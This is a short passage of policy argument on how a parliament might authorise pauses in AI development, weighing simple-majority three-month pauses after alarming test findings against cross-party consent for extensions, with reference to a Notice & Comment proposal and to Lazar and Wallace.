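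A long halt also needs broader consent than a testing rule, which could reasonably pass by a single vote. A proposal in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, would make "transformative emergency action" legitimate only with genuine agreement across parties and political institutions. It adds a second requirement to guard against agreement that comes only from fear. The proposal's standard would be a good one for a long halt, even one passed by Parliament as an ordinary law, but it would let a determined minority block a halt that was necessary.

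Lazar and Wallace, in *A Reply to Our Critics*, count flexibility among democracy's main strengths, and Parliament could build it into AI oversight. It could let a simple majority pause development for three months when testers find something alarming, but require cross-party agreement for each extension. The country could then act quickly, but ministers couldn't prolong the pause for years without persuading their opponents.
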